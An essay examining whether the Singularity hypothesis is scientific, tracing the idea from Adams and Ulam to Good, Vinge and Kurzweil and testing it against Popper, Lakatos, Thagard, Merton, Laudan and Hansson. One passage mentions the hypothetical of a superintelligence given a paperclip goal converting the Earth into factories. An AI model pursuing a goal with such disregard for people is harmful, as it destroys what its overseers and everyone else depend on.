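# Is the Singularity hypothesis scientific? Testability, source data, peer review and the comparison with religion

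## What does the Singularity hypothesis say, and why is its scientific standing disputed?

The technological singularity is a predicted point or period at which technological change transforms human affairs beyond present understanding. Most writers who predict it expect greater-than-human intelligence to cause it, either in machines or in technologically enhanced people, and many expect it before the middle of the twenty-first century. The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a transformation is coming. Supporters base it partly on long-term records of accelerating technological change and partly on an argument about machines that design better machines. Critics reply that it is not a scientific hypothesis. The dispute is hard to follow because people use the word "singularity" for several predictions, which entered the discussion at different times.

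### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea of the Singularity, which is older than the name, to the American writer Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed measuring technical progress by how much coal a society burns. In 1909 he drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line, which he expected it to reach by about 2025.

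The word "singularity" came from an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's summary, written after his friend's death, though later writers, including Kurzweil, quote it as von Neumann's own words. It gives no date or growth curve and does not mention thinking machines.

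The statistician Irving John Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he would not speculate about later ones: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Muehlhauser noted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments on the subject, that Good had described the mechanism as early as 1959. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

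Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought that von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, in his view, the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb.

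The best-known defence comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He predicted that this would happen in about 2045. He based his argument on a "law of accelerating returns", under which evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up because each stage uses the products of the last to create the next. He supported the law with curves of computing power per dollar and a graph of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

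### Three claims under one name

These authors make at least three different predictions between them, any one of which could be true while the others were false.

Kurzweil's main claim is about a trend. Eden and colleagues set out the reasoning, which they call the Argument from Acceleration, in four steps:

1. Technological progress has long been accelerating.
2. There are good reasons to think that it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
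3. If it does, technology will radically transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So this transformation is likely.

Historical data are directly relevant only to step 1. Step 2 is a forecast, and most objections to the argument's premises concern this step. Step 3 is about how technology affects people, and someone could accept decades of ever cheaper computing and still doubt this step.

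Vinge's "opaque wall across the future" is a claim about knowledge. If people cannot follow the thoughts of minds far greater than their own, nobody living before the Singularity can predict what comes after it. Writers often compare this limit to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which no light can reach an outside observer. Eden and colleagues count Kurzweil among those who see such a barrier. Yet he thinks people can say meaningful things about the far side because they can build mental models, and he makes many such statements, including that intelligence will spread from Earth and saturate the matter of the universe. He seems to hold a much weaker form of the horizon claim than Vinge does.

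Good's explosion is a claim about a mechanism and does not depend on any historical trend. It could follow a century of stagnation, provided that someone then built the first machine, and technology could accelerate for a long time without machines ever redesigning themselves. The explosion requires each improvement in a machine's ability to design to make the next improvement come sooner. Good took this for granted, and much of the later argument is about whether that assumption is justified.

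The proposed common definition has changed. Eden and colleagues counted an account as a singularity hypothesis if and only if it included both acceleration and discontinuity. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for a London think tank, the Sapience Project, added superintelligence as a third element, which Eden said the earlier definition had left implicit. The conversation that Ulam reported would not qualify under the longer definition.

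### Machines or enhanced people

Accounts of the Singularity also differ over who will become superintelligent. In some, software becomes more intelligent than its makers. In others, people raise their own abilities through brain-computer links, changes to their biology or, sometimes, the copying of whole brains into computers. Vinge allowed for both. He called the second "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely easier, because the hardest parts of a mind to build had already evolved. Kurzweil expects humans and machines to merge until there is no distinction between them.

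Eden blames much of the confusion in the debate on people who mix up the machine and enhancement versions of the Singularity. Writers usually present the machine version as one of the greatest threats to human existence, and the enhancement version as an escape from disease, ageing and hunger. Vinge's view doesn't quite fit that division. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer path but ended up unsure, pointing out that humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

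A program that outperforms people at mathematics is relevant to the machine version of the hypothesis, but it reveals little about whether people will be able to merge with machines.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

"Acceleration" leaves open how fast things accelerate, and a great deal turns on the answer. A simple equation brings out the possibilities:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is intelligence, or any other measure of technological capability, and dI/dt is its rate of growth over time t. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent k is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much the present level of I speeds up its further growth. Suppose I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year, so that growth begins at 10 percent a year whatever the value of k.

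| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The pattern follows from the percentage growth rate, which is c·I^(k−1). With k = 0.5, the rate falls as I rises, reaching 5 percent by year 20. With k = 1, it stays at 10 percent. This is exponential growth, in which I becomes very large but is finite on every date. With k = 1.5, the rate climbs as I rises, to 40 percent a year when I is 16 and 200 percent when I is 400. The solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², and the denominator is zero at year 20. This is hyperbolic growth, the only one of the three cases with a singularity in the mathematical sense.

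For any k above 1, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(c(k−1)) years, which is year 100 for k = 1.1 and year 1,000 for k = 1.01. But after the first twenty years, the curve for k = 1.01 stands at 7.5 and the plain exponential at 7.4, so a modest error in the data could hide the difference between a curve that reaches infinity and one that never does. Real quantities do not become infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail at some time before the date it gives for infinity, and it gives no information about what happens then.

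A logistic curve, or S-curve, adds a ceiling M:

dI/dt = c·I·(1 − I/M)

If M = 1,000, with the same start and the same c, the logistic curve gives I = 7.34 after twenty years, less than one percent below the exponential. After a hundred years the exponential has passed 22,000, while the logistic curve has reached about 957 and is flattening out. Someone with only the first twenty years of data would find it very hard to tell which curve they were on.

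Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential, unlike the hyperbolic curve that Adams drew with its vertical line. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to Kurzweil's book, starts with W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, then W grows exponentially, as in the case k = 1. Kurzweil then supposes that the resources society devotes to computing also grow exponentially. This multiplies the growth rate of W by an exponentially growing factor, which makes W a double exponential. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, but W is finite on every date. He finds this pattern in his data, where computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year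 by 2005.

In the appendix, Kurzweil also considers hyperbolic growth, showing that dW/dt = W^a produces a singularity at a definite time whenever a is greater than 1. He rejects this case because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. In the main text, he likewise writes that growth rates will "still be finite" but so extreme that history will seem to rupture, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves.

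The year 2045 is therefore not a special point on Kurzweil's curve. It is the year by which, in a forecast quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his claims, people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* derives the word "singularity" from the point where a mathematical function goes to infinity. If that derivation is right, the name does not fit the curve. Eden and colleagues think that the authors chose the word more for its associations with black holes. In that case the mismatch matters less, but "singularity" becomes a metaphor, which a critic cannot check against a graph.

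Good and Vinge gave no equation. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but he reasoned that smarter entities would create still smarter ones on ever shorter timescales, which seems closer to k above 1. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's paragraph as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", which is close to asking for the value of k. The physicist Theodore Modis, a sceptic, maintains that technological progress always levels off after periods of apparent acceleration, as in logistic growth. Vinge himself wrote that if single neurons turned out to do far more computing than most people believed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never come.

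All of this assumes that I can be measured. Computing power per dollar can be, but Eden doubts that anyone has a suitable scale for intelligence, because IQ tests cannot capture a mind far beyond the human range and the most general measure that theorists have proposed relies on a quantity that is very hard to establish. The choice of scale can also change the shape of the curve. For example, if intelligence rises by one fixed step each time computing power doubles, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in intelligence.

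### The demand for a falsifiable conjecture

Writers disagreed about the cause of the singularity, its timing, and whether it was an event or a period, which led Eden and colleagues to wonder whether the notion was coherent at all. They concluded that someone would have to restate any version as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture" before the scientific community could take it up. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Their conclusion implies that in 2012 these editors, who took the subject seriously, thought the existing versions did not yet meet that standard.

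The editors sent fifteen questions to economists, computer scientists, biologists, mathematicians, philosophers and futurists. They first asked what exactly the hypothesis claims, then what its empirical content is, including whether and how anyone can refute or corroborate it. They asked what is supposed to be accelerating, and by which measure. They also asked whether Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is on a par with the laws of thermodynamics. This question is central to the accelerating-change argument, because a law of nature justifies extrapolation in a way that several good years in one industry do not. For the intelligence explosion, they asked what the necessary and sufficient conditions are and how likely it is. Their last question was whether one can speak of a singularity in a single domain, such as chess or face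 recognition. If so, there may be past cases to learn from.

The replies became the 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Eden later described as the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence. It includes a full part by sceptics, and most chapters are followed by a short response from another contributor or critic. Springer, the publisher, acknowledges in its description of the book that many commentators doubt the scientific rigour of the forecasts and reject them as speculative.

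Eden returned to the subject in 2016 and complained that critics often attacked the wrong target. He used the term "pulp" singularities for the plots of films such as *Terminator*, in which a malevolent machine sends robots to hunt people down, and denied that they are scientific hypotheses. He argued that serious authors reject the robot uprising as a projection of human emotions onto machines and worry instead about indifference. For example, a superintelligence carelessly given the goal of making paperclips might turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories without any ill will. The distinction is fair and answers some easy mockery, but it does not settle whether the remaining hypotheses are scientific, because they may still be compatible with every possible observation.

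Critics make four objections to those remaining hypotheses. They argue that the hypotheses are untestable, since supporters can always postpone the date and nobody can observe in advance what would follow the Singularity. They also argue that the data are bad, because the people who compiled the milestone lists and trend curves selected points that make history appear to accelerate. A third objection is that much of the work has bypassed peer review, the assessment of a study by independent specialists, and has reached the public through popular books, websites and institutes' own reports. Finally, some critics, echoed in the taunt "rapture of the nerds", hold that belief in the Singularity is a religious hope of transcendence and immortality, accepted on faith.

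## What makes a claim or a research programme scientific?

All four objections assume some standard of what counts as science, but critics rarely say which one. Philosophers call the search for such a standard the demarcation problem. Some have based the standard on the logic of a claim, others on how a theory develops over decades or how its supporters behave. They mostly took their examples from physics, astrology, psychoanalysis and Marxism, so it isn't obvious what each standard implies for a forecast about technology.

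### Falsifiability and the missing date

In the lecture *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) traced the best-known answer to Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation excited him and his fellow students, who were also discussing Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology". Popper did some social work with Adler, and once described to him a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. He said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

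Popper objected that nothing could count against Adler's psychological theory. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Einstein, by contrast, predicted that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, his theory would have been wrong.

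Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable. Because confirmations are easy to find, he argued, they should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people who did not hold the theory would have expected something else. He also thought that some theories are more testable than others because they rule out more.

The forecast "superhuman AI will come some day" could be proved true, but no observation on any date could prove it false. If no such AI exists in 2100, or in 3000, it could still come later. "Superhuman AI will come by 2045" can be checked on 1 January 2046, provided the forecaster has defined superhuman AI. Popper called it a "typical soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail, and a forecast with a date can be just as vague.

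Falsifiability can favour the side one would not expect. A sceptic who says that superhuman AI will never come has made a falsifiable claim, since a single such machine would refute it, while a believer who says that it will come some day has not. Yet the sceptic may have no more evidence than the believer. A forecast that superhuman AI will arrive on 4 March 2031 would be even more falsifiable, but it would be worthless without some reason for choosing that day.

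Even a forecast with a date can be hard to test. A 2005 forecast that an event would happen by 2045 cannot be refuted until 2045, unless the theory behind it also implies something earlier, such as the price of computing in 2015. Many forecasters also give probabilities, and a 70 percent chance of superhuman AI by 2045 is compatible with either outcome. Testing such a forecaster requires many forecasts. Of a hundred independent forecasts at 70 percent, about seventy should come true, and if only forty do, something is wrong with the method.

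If superhuman AI has not arrived by 2046, a forecaster who predicted it by then can still move the date to 2060. Popper accepted that supporters can always save a theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it after the fact, but he held that doing so destroys, or at least lowers, its scientific status. He thought Marx's followers had done this after the theory's early, testable predictions turned out false.

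### Popper's argument against predicting history

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper made a much more sweeping objection to forecasts of this sort. By historicism he meant the view that social scientists should aim to predict history, and can do so by discovering the laws or trends of its development. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the preface, where Popper says that his earlier papers had only shown historicism to be a poor method, and that he could now refute it "for strictly logical reasons". His argument has five steps:

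1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are pursuing an aim that they cannot achieve.

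People who expect a Singularity can hardly deny Popper's first premise, because they think new technology will transform history. A column on Mises Wire, a website of free-market economists, identifies the second premise as the key step. Popper defended it by arguing that nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. A physicist who predicted the whole of special relativity in 1890 would already have had the theory, so it would have been discovered in 1890 instead of 1905. Popper also argued that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

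Christian Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), applied Popper's critique to Kurzweil, likening the futurists' exponential laws to the laws of development that historicists believed in. Perone objects to futurists presenting their predictions as science, though he considers the predictions important and does not dispute them. He relies mainly on Popper's warnings about the appeal of prophecy and does not discuss premise 2, so his post adds little to the logical argument.

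The obvious reply to Popper is that one can forecast the rate of progress without knowing what the discoveries will be. An insurer cannot tell which customers will die next year but knows roughly how many will. An engineer can expect the price of transistors to keep falling at about its usual pace without knowing which inventions will lower it. The relativity example shows only that nobody can foresee the content of a discovery. Popper limited his conclusion in much the same way, writing that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions.

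This reply works against anyone who says that technological forecasting is logically impossible, but it is less help with the Singularity. The insurer has thousands of broadly similar customers and decades of records, and transistors get cheaper through a great many small improvements. If superhuman AI depends on one idea that nobody has had yet, nobody can use a smooth curve of computing power to predict when it will arrive. A forecaster who relies on the curve therefore has to argue that no such idea is missing, or that more computing power will make it easier to find. Sceptics face the same difficulty, because if premise 2 is true, nobody can scientifically predict that the missing idea will fail to arrive by 2045.

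### Trends and laws

Popper also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, and it rules things out, as the conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine. A trend is a fact about a particular place and period, such as the growth of a country's population during the nineteenth century. Popper pointed out that a trend may change within a decade even if it has lasted for hundreds or thousands of years. He accepted that trends exist and that people can explain them, but an explained trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

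Farnam Street, a website about reasoning, reproduces Karl Popper's example of a caterpillar. Someone who has watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, cannot foresee that it will turn into a butterfly. The history of technology on Earth is also a single case.

By this standard Moore's law is a trend, despite its name. It lasts as long as engineers can fit more transistors on a chip and companies find it worth paying for the factories. Kurzweil has a partial answer, because he bases his law of accelerating returns on a mechanism. If he is right about the mechanism, it explains the trend. He would still have to list the conditions the trend depends on, such as continued investment and the absence of a nearby physical limit, and give reasons to expect them to hold until 2045.

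A forecaster can also partly avoid the caterpillar problem by studying many individual technologies instead of the single history of technology as a whole. The forecaster can then check how often their growth curves levelled off and after how long.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Imre Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk for the Open University, objected that real scientists do not behave as Popper's standard requires. They "have thick skins", he said, and do not give up a good theory merely because facts contradict it. When a planet strays from the path that Newton's laws imply, astronomers check whether the atmosphere has distorted their observations, or suppose that an unseen planet is pulling on it. They found Neptune this way in 1846. They later proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and the orbit remained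 a puzzle until Einstein explained it. Astronomers used the same reasoning in both cases, so nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which proposal would succeed.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single hypotheses. A programme has a hard core, the few claims that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and supporters change these assumptions when a prediction fails. The programme also has a "heuristic", a set of methods for solving problems. A programme is progressive if it predicts new facts, which people had not imagined or had denied, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust their theories to fit known facts.

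Lakatos's best example was Halley's comet. Most people in the 1680s regarded comets as warnings from God, but Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that one of them would return some seventy years later. He gave only a rough date, around the end of 1758, although Lakatos said that he calculated the return to the minute. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues later predicted that the comet would pass closest to the sun in the middle of April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so in the middle of March. The true story is more useful than Lakatos's version for anyone judging a forecast, because Clairaut stated a margin of error in advance and the comet nearly fell outside it.

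Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer in absolute terms, that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. These bold predictions failed, and Marxists explained each failure after the event.

One can describe the accelerating-change argument in the same terms. Its hard core would be the claim that technological progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. The belt would include the choice of what to measure, the amount of computing thought to match a human brain, and the predicted dates. Suppose that chips stop improving on schedule and a supporter says that progress has moved to another kind of hardware. Lakatos would not object to the move in itself. It would be progressive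 if the supporter used it to derive a new prediction, such as a price of computing five years later that rival forecasters thought absurdly low, and the prediction turned out to be right. If the supporter just pointed to whichever technology was still improving, the programme would be degenerating.

Lakatos set no deadline for a research programme to produce successful predictions. He wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may take decades to produce them, and he did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme in the hope of improving it, so long as its record stays public. This makes his criterion hard to use against any programme in its early decades, but critics can still check whether supporters published new predictions before the event and kept the failed ones on record.

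### Rivals, critics and colleagues

Paul Thagard (1978), in *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, added the behaviour of a theory's practitioners to the criteria. He called a theory pseudoscientific if it has both progressed less than its rivals over a long period and faces many unsolved problems, and if the people who work on it make little attempt to solve those problems, show no concern for comparing it with the alternatives, and consider evidence selectively. A theory can therefore be scientific in one century and pseudoscientific in another. Thagard could treat astrology as part of the scientific work of Ptolemy and Kepler while condemning its modern practitioners.

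Sven Ove Hansson's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008, revised 2025) contrasts Thagard's view with Lakatos's. If a discipline makes no progress although its members work hard to improve it, Lakatos would call it pseudoscientific and Thagard would not. Hansson also cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that astronomers could respond to a failed prediction by taking new measurements or adjusting the theory, while astrologers had no constructive use for their failures.

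The alternatives to continued acceleration are forecasts in which technology levels off or keeps growing at a steady rate. A forecaster who fits both an exponential and a logistic curve to the same data and reports which fits better does what Thagard wanted, even if the result is unclear. Someone who draws only the exponential and then collects examples of things that have sped up skips this comparison. Applying the criterion to a whole movement is harder, because the answer depends on whether the "community" consists of a few dozen researchers or of everyone who has read the popular books. Thagard later replaced the criterion with a looser set of typical features, which *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria* presents alongside the original.

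The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, had described what keeps a scientific community in order. He named four norms:

- Universalism: researchers judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it.
- "Communism": findings belong to everyone, so researchers publish them and do not keep them secret.
- Disinterestedness: scientific institutions restrain personal motives such as ambition.
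- Organized scepticism: researchers suspend judgement and examine every belief by evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions treat as sacred.

Merton thought fraud was rare in science because expert colleagues checked one another's results, not because scientists were more honest than other people. These checks are weaker when a scientist addresses the public, and Merton warned that people can then claim the authority of science for doctrines that have not earned it. He had in mind totalitarian spokesmen on race and history, but a futurist who writes for a general audience also avoids some of the usual checks.

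Merton's norms describe how scientists behave and shouldn't be used to test whether a claim is true. A forecaster who keeps a method secret may still be right, though outsiders cannot tell skill from luck. In his entry, Hansson discusses a recent proposal by the philosophers Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen to make open sharing the mark of science. Their standard would count closed commercial research as pseudoscientific even if its methods and results were flawless. Since companies do much of the most advanced work on AI, it would exclude a good deal of relevant evidence.

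### Laudan's objection and the return of lists

Larry Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that the search for a criterion to separate science from non-science had failed. In Laudan's view, a useful criterion must give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, because excluding astrology requires a necessary condition and establishing that physics is a science requires a sufficient one. The criterion must also fit the cases on which most people agree and identify a feature that makes scientific beliefs better supported than others.

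Laudan thought that every proposed criterion for science fell short. Popper's criterion admits flat-earthers, astrologers and people who predict the imminent end of the world, if they name some observation that would change their minds. A prediction that the world will end next Thursday, for example, is falsifiable. Requiring that claims be well tested does not help, because there is excellent evidence in carpentry that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, while parts of cosmology are highly speculative. Progress is not unique to science either, since literary critics and military strategists can also claim to know more than their predecessors did. Laudan recommended dropping the words "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" and asking how good the evidence for a claim is.

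According to Hansson's entry, Popper held that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a refutation, so a preacher who announces a new date on Friday is no longer doing science. This answer is sensible, but it depends on the preacher's behaviour, so a critic can no longer settle the matter by examining the forecast alone.

Many philosophers were unwilling to give up the distinction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, the debate revived after a volume of replies to Laudan, which included a chapter by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. Hansson finds it paradoxical that philosophers disagree almost completely about the criteria but nearly all agree about particular cases, including astrology, homeopathy and creationism.

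By Hansson's own definition, a doctrine is pseudoscientific if it is not scientific and its major proponents try to create the impression that it is the most reliable knowledge on its subject. A novelist who imagines a Singularity is therefore not a pseudoscientist, and neither is a researcher who labels a forecast as speculation. Isolated mistakes are not pseudoscience either. In Hansson's example, a biochemist who does sloppy experiments on many different topics is doing bad science, but it becomes pseudoscience if the biochemist keeps doing sloppy experiments in support of one deviant theory.

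To recognise such cases, Hansson published a list of seven warning signs in 1983:

1. Supporters believe that certain people have a special ability to determine the truth.
2. They rely on experiments that others cannot repeat.
3. They use handpicked examples.
4. They do not test the theory although they could.
5. They disregard observations that conflict with it.
6. They arrange tests so that the outcome can only confirm it.
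7. They give up good explanations without replacing them.

Most of these apply easily to forecasting. For example, a forecaster who graphs only the technologies that sped up is using handpicked examples. A forecaster who loosens the definition of success after the deadline makes the test impossible to fail.

Lists of criteria have an obvious weakness in that they have no natural end. The philosopher Angelo Fasce collected 70 criteria from 21 published lists, and nobody has found a principled way to weight them. One response, which Hansson attributes to John Dupré, is to treat science as a family resemblance, in which each science has many of the typical features but need not have any particular one. A critic who takes this approach cannot dismiss a hypothesis for a single failing and has to look at the whole record. This takes longer, but it suits a subject in which the claims, the data and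 the people may merit different assessments.

### What it is fair to ask of a forecast

Some of these demands would disqualify almost any statement about the future, so it helps to try them on forecasts that most scientists accept, such as population projections. Demographers start with the number of people of each age and sex, then apply assumed rates of birth, death and migration to calculate the numbers in later years. The method works well for a few decades because most of the people concerned are already alive, including everyone who will be forty in 2060.

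Population projections have a good but uneven record. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for the year 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. American demographers of the 1930s did much worse. They expected the population of the United States to level off within a few decades and did not foresee the baby boom.

Population projections are falsifiable only in a qualified sense, because they are conditional. If birth rates differ from those assumed, demographers can say that the condition was not met. They could excuse any failure this way if the condition were vague, but they publish the assumed rates, so anyone can later put in the real ones and check whether the method gives the right answer. It is therefore fair for forecasters to attach conditions, provided they state them in advance in a form that others can measure.

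Demographers cannot foresee discoveries. Antibiotics and the contraceptive pill both changed population growth, and nobody in 1900 could have described either. Demographers also rely on trends rather than a law of population growth. They understand the conditions behind those trends well, and they account for what they cannot know by giving a range that widens with time. It would be unreasonable to ask more than this of technology forecasters.

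Lakatos's demand for stunning predictions also looks too strict here. Population projections are rarely surprising. People trust them because they are more accurate than cruder methods, such as assuming that the whole population will keep growing at its present rate. But they easily meet Thagard's and Merton's demands. Demographers publish their data, and research groups in Vienna and Seattle issue rival projections that differ from the United Nations' on when world population will peak.

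The comparison with demography is seriously limited because nobody can build a record of forecasting errors for a transformation that would happen only once. Demographers know how large their errors usually are because they have tried their method on many countries over many decades. It is still fair to ask forecasters of such a transformation to test the parts of their argument that can be checked repeatedly, such as the measured trends, the proposed mechanism and predictions for the next few years.

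### Five working tests

These demands overlap enough to give five tests, which one can apply separately to a single forecast or to a whole programme:

1. Empirical content. The claim must rule out some observation by some date, with its terms defined well enough that supporters and critics would agree on whether it had failed. If the forecast is a probability, there must be enough similar forecasts to score.
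2. Sound data. The forecaster must choose the data by a rule fixed beforehand, and someone else who applied the same rule should get nearly the same curve. The conclusion should also survive reasonable changes in the starting date and the unit of measurement.
3. Successful new predictions. Some predictions must have come true that supporters published before the event and that rival views made unlikely. Fitting a curve to the past does not count, and nor does predicting that computers will be faster next year.
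4. Open criticism. Other people must be able to examine the data and methods, including specialists with no stake in the result, and supporters must compare their forecast with the best rival and answer the strongest objections.
5. An honest response to failure. Supporters must keep failed predictions on the record and judge them by the original wording. If they then change a date or an assumption, they should explain what went wrong and derive from the change something new that could also turn out to be false.

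## Can an intelligence explosion be tested before it happens?

Although an intelligence explosion would happen at most once, Good's mechanism depends on ordinary claims about research, and people can already test some of them.

Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. This does not follow, because the second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third might take longer to design than the second did. The argument needs four steps:

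1. Machines come to match human researchers at improving AI.
2. Their work makes AI research go faster than it would with people alone.
3. Further improvements do not become harder so quickly that they cancel the gain.
4. No shortage of computing power, data or time for experiments stops the loop.

Steps 1 and 2 could be true even if steps 3 and 4 are false. A laboratory could hand all its research to machines and still see progress slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Good. It distinguishes automating research from what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

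### Chalmers's argument and its proviso

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of Good's argument in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
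3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so he was far more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil. He supported premise 1 partly by pointing out that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Premise 2 assumes that people will build the first AI by a method they can keep improving, and premise 3 is Good's feedback loop.

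Chalmers predicted AI++ only "absent defeaters", and he defined a defeater as something that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. If the term covered anything that prevented AI++, the prediction could never fail. Shrinking returns to research are not a defeater under his definition, because they would mean that the capacity itself was too weak, and premise 3 would be false. The argument therefore rules out a world in which well-funded laboratories have machines beyond the human level and spend many decades trying to improve them with little result.

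The proviso is weakest on resources, because Chalmers also allowed that a shortage of them could be a defeater. Suppose AI research stalls in 2035 because nobody can build power stations fast enough. A supporter could call this a defeater, while a sceptic could call it the bottleneck that sceptics had predicted. Demographers avoid such disputes by publishing the birth rates they assume. Someone who relies on the proviso could likewise state in advance how much money and computing power they assume, but Chalmers did not. His version is falsifiable, but it is of little use as a test because the wait would be decades or centuries.

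The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Chalmers supported it with a "proportionality thesis", the claim that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer could then produce one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. As evidence he cited Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in design ability over an average person enabled him to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important.

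Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that the example of Turing is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also objected that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem sound. The example also doesn't show whether the tenth generation of self-improving machines would gain as much as the first.

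### Is the word itself the problem?

A 2023 article in *Philosophy & Technology* argues that the concept of a technological singularity is beyond repair and that people should give it up. The argument is a trilemma. If the term is literal, it refers to a point where a mathematical function goes to infinity, which probably never happens in nature. If it is a metaphor for radical change, the available data do not settle whether the change is coming. If it is neither, claims about the Singularity are meaningless.

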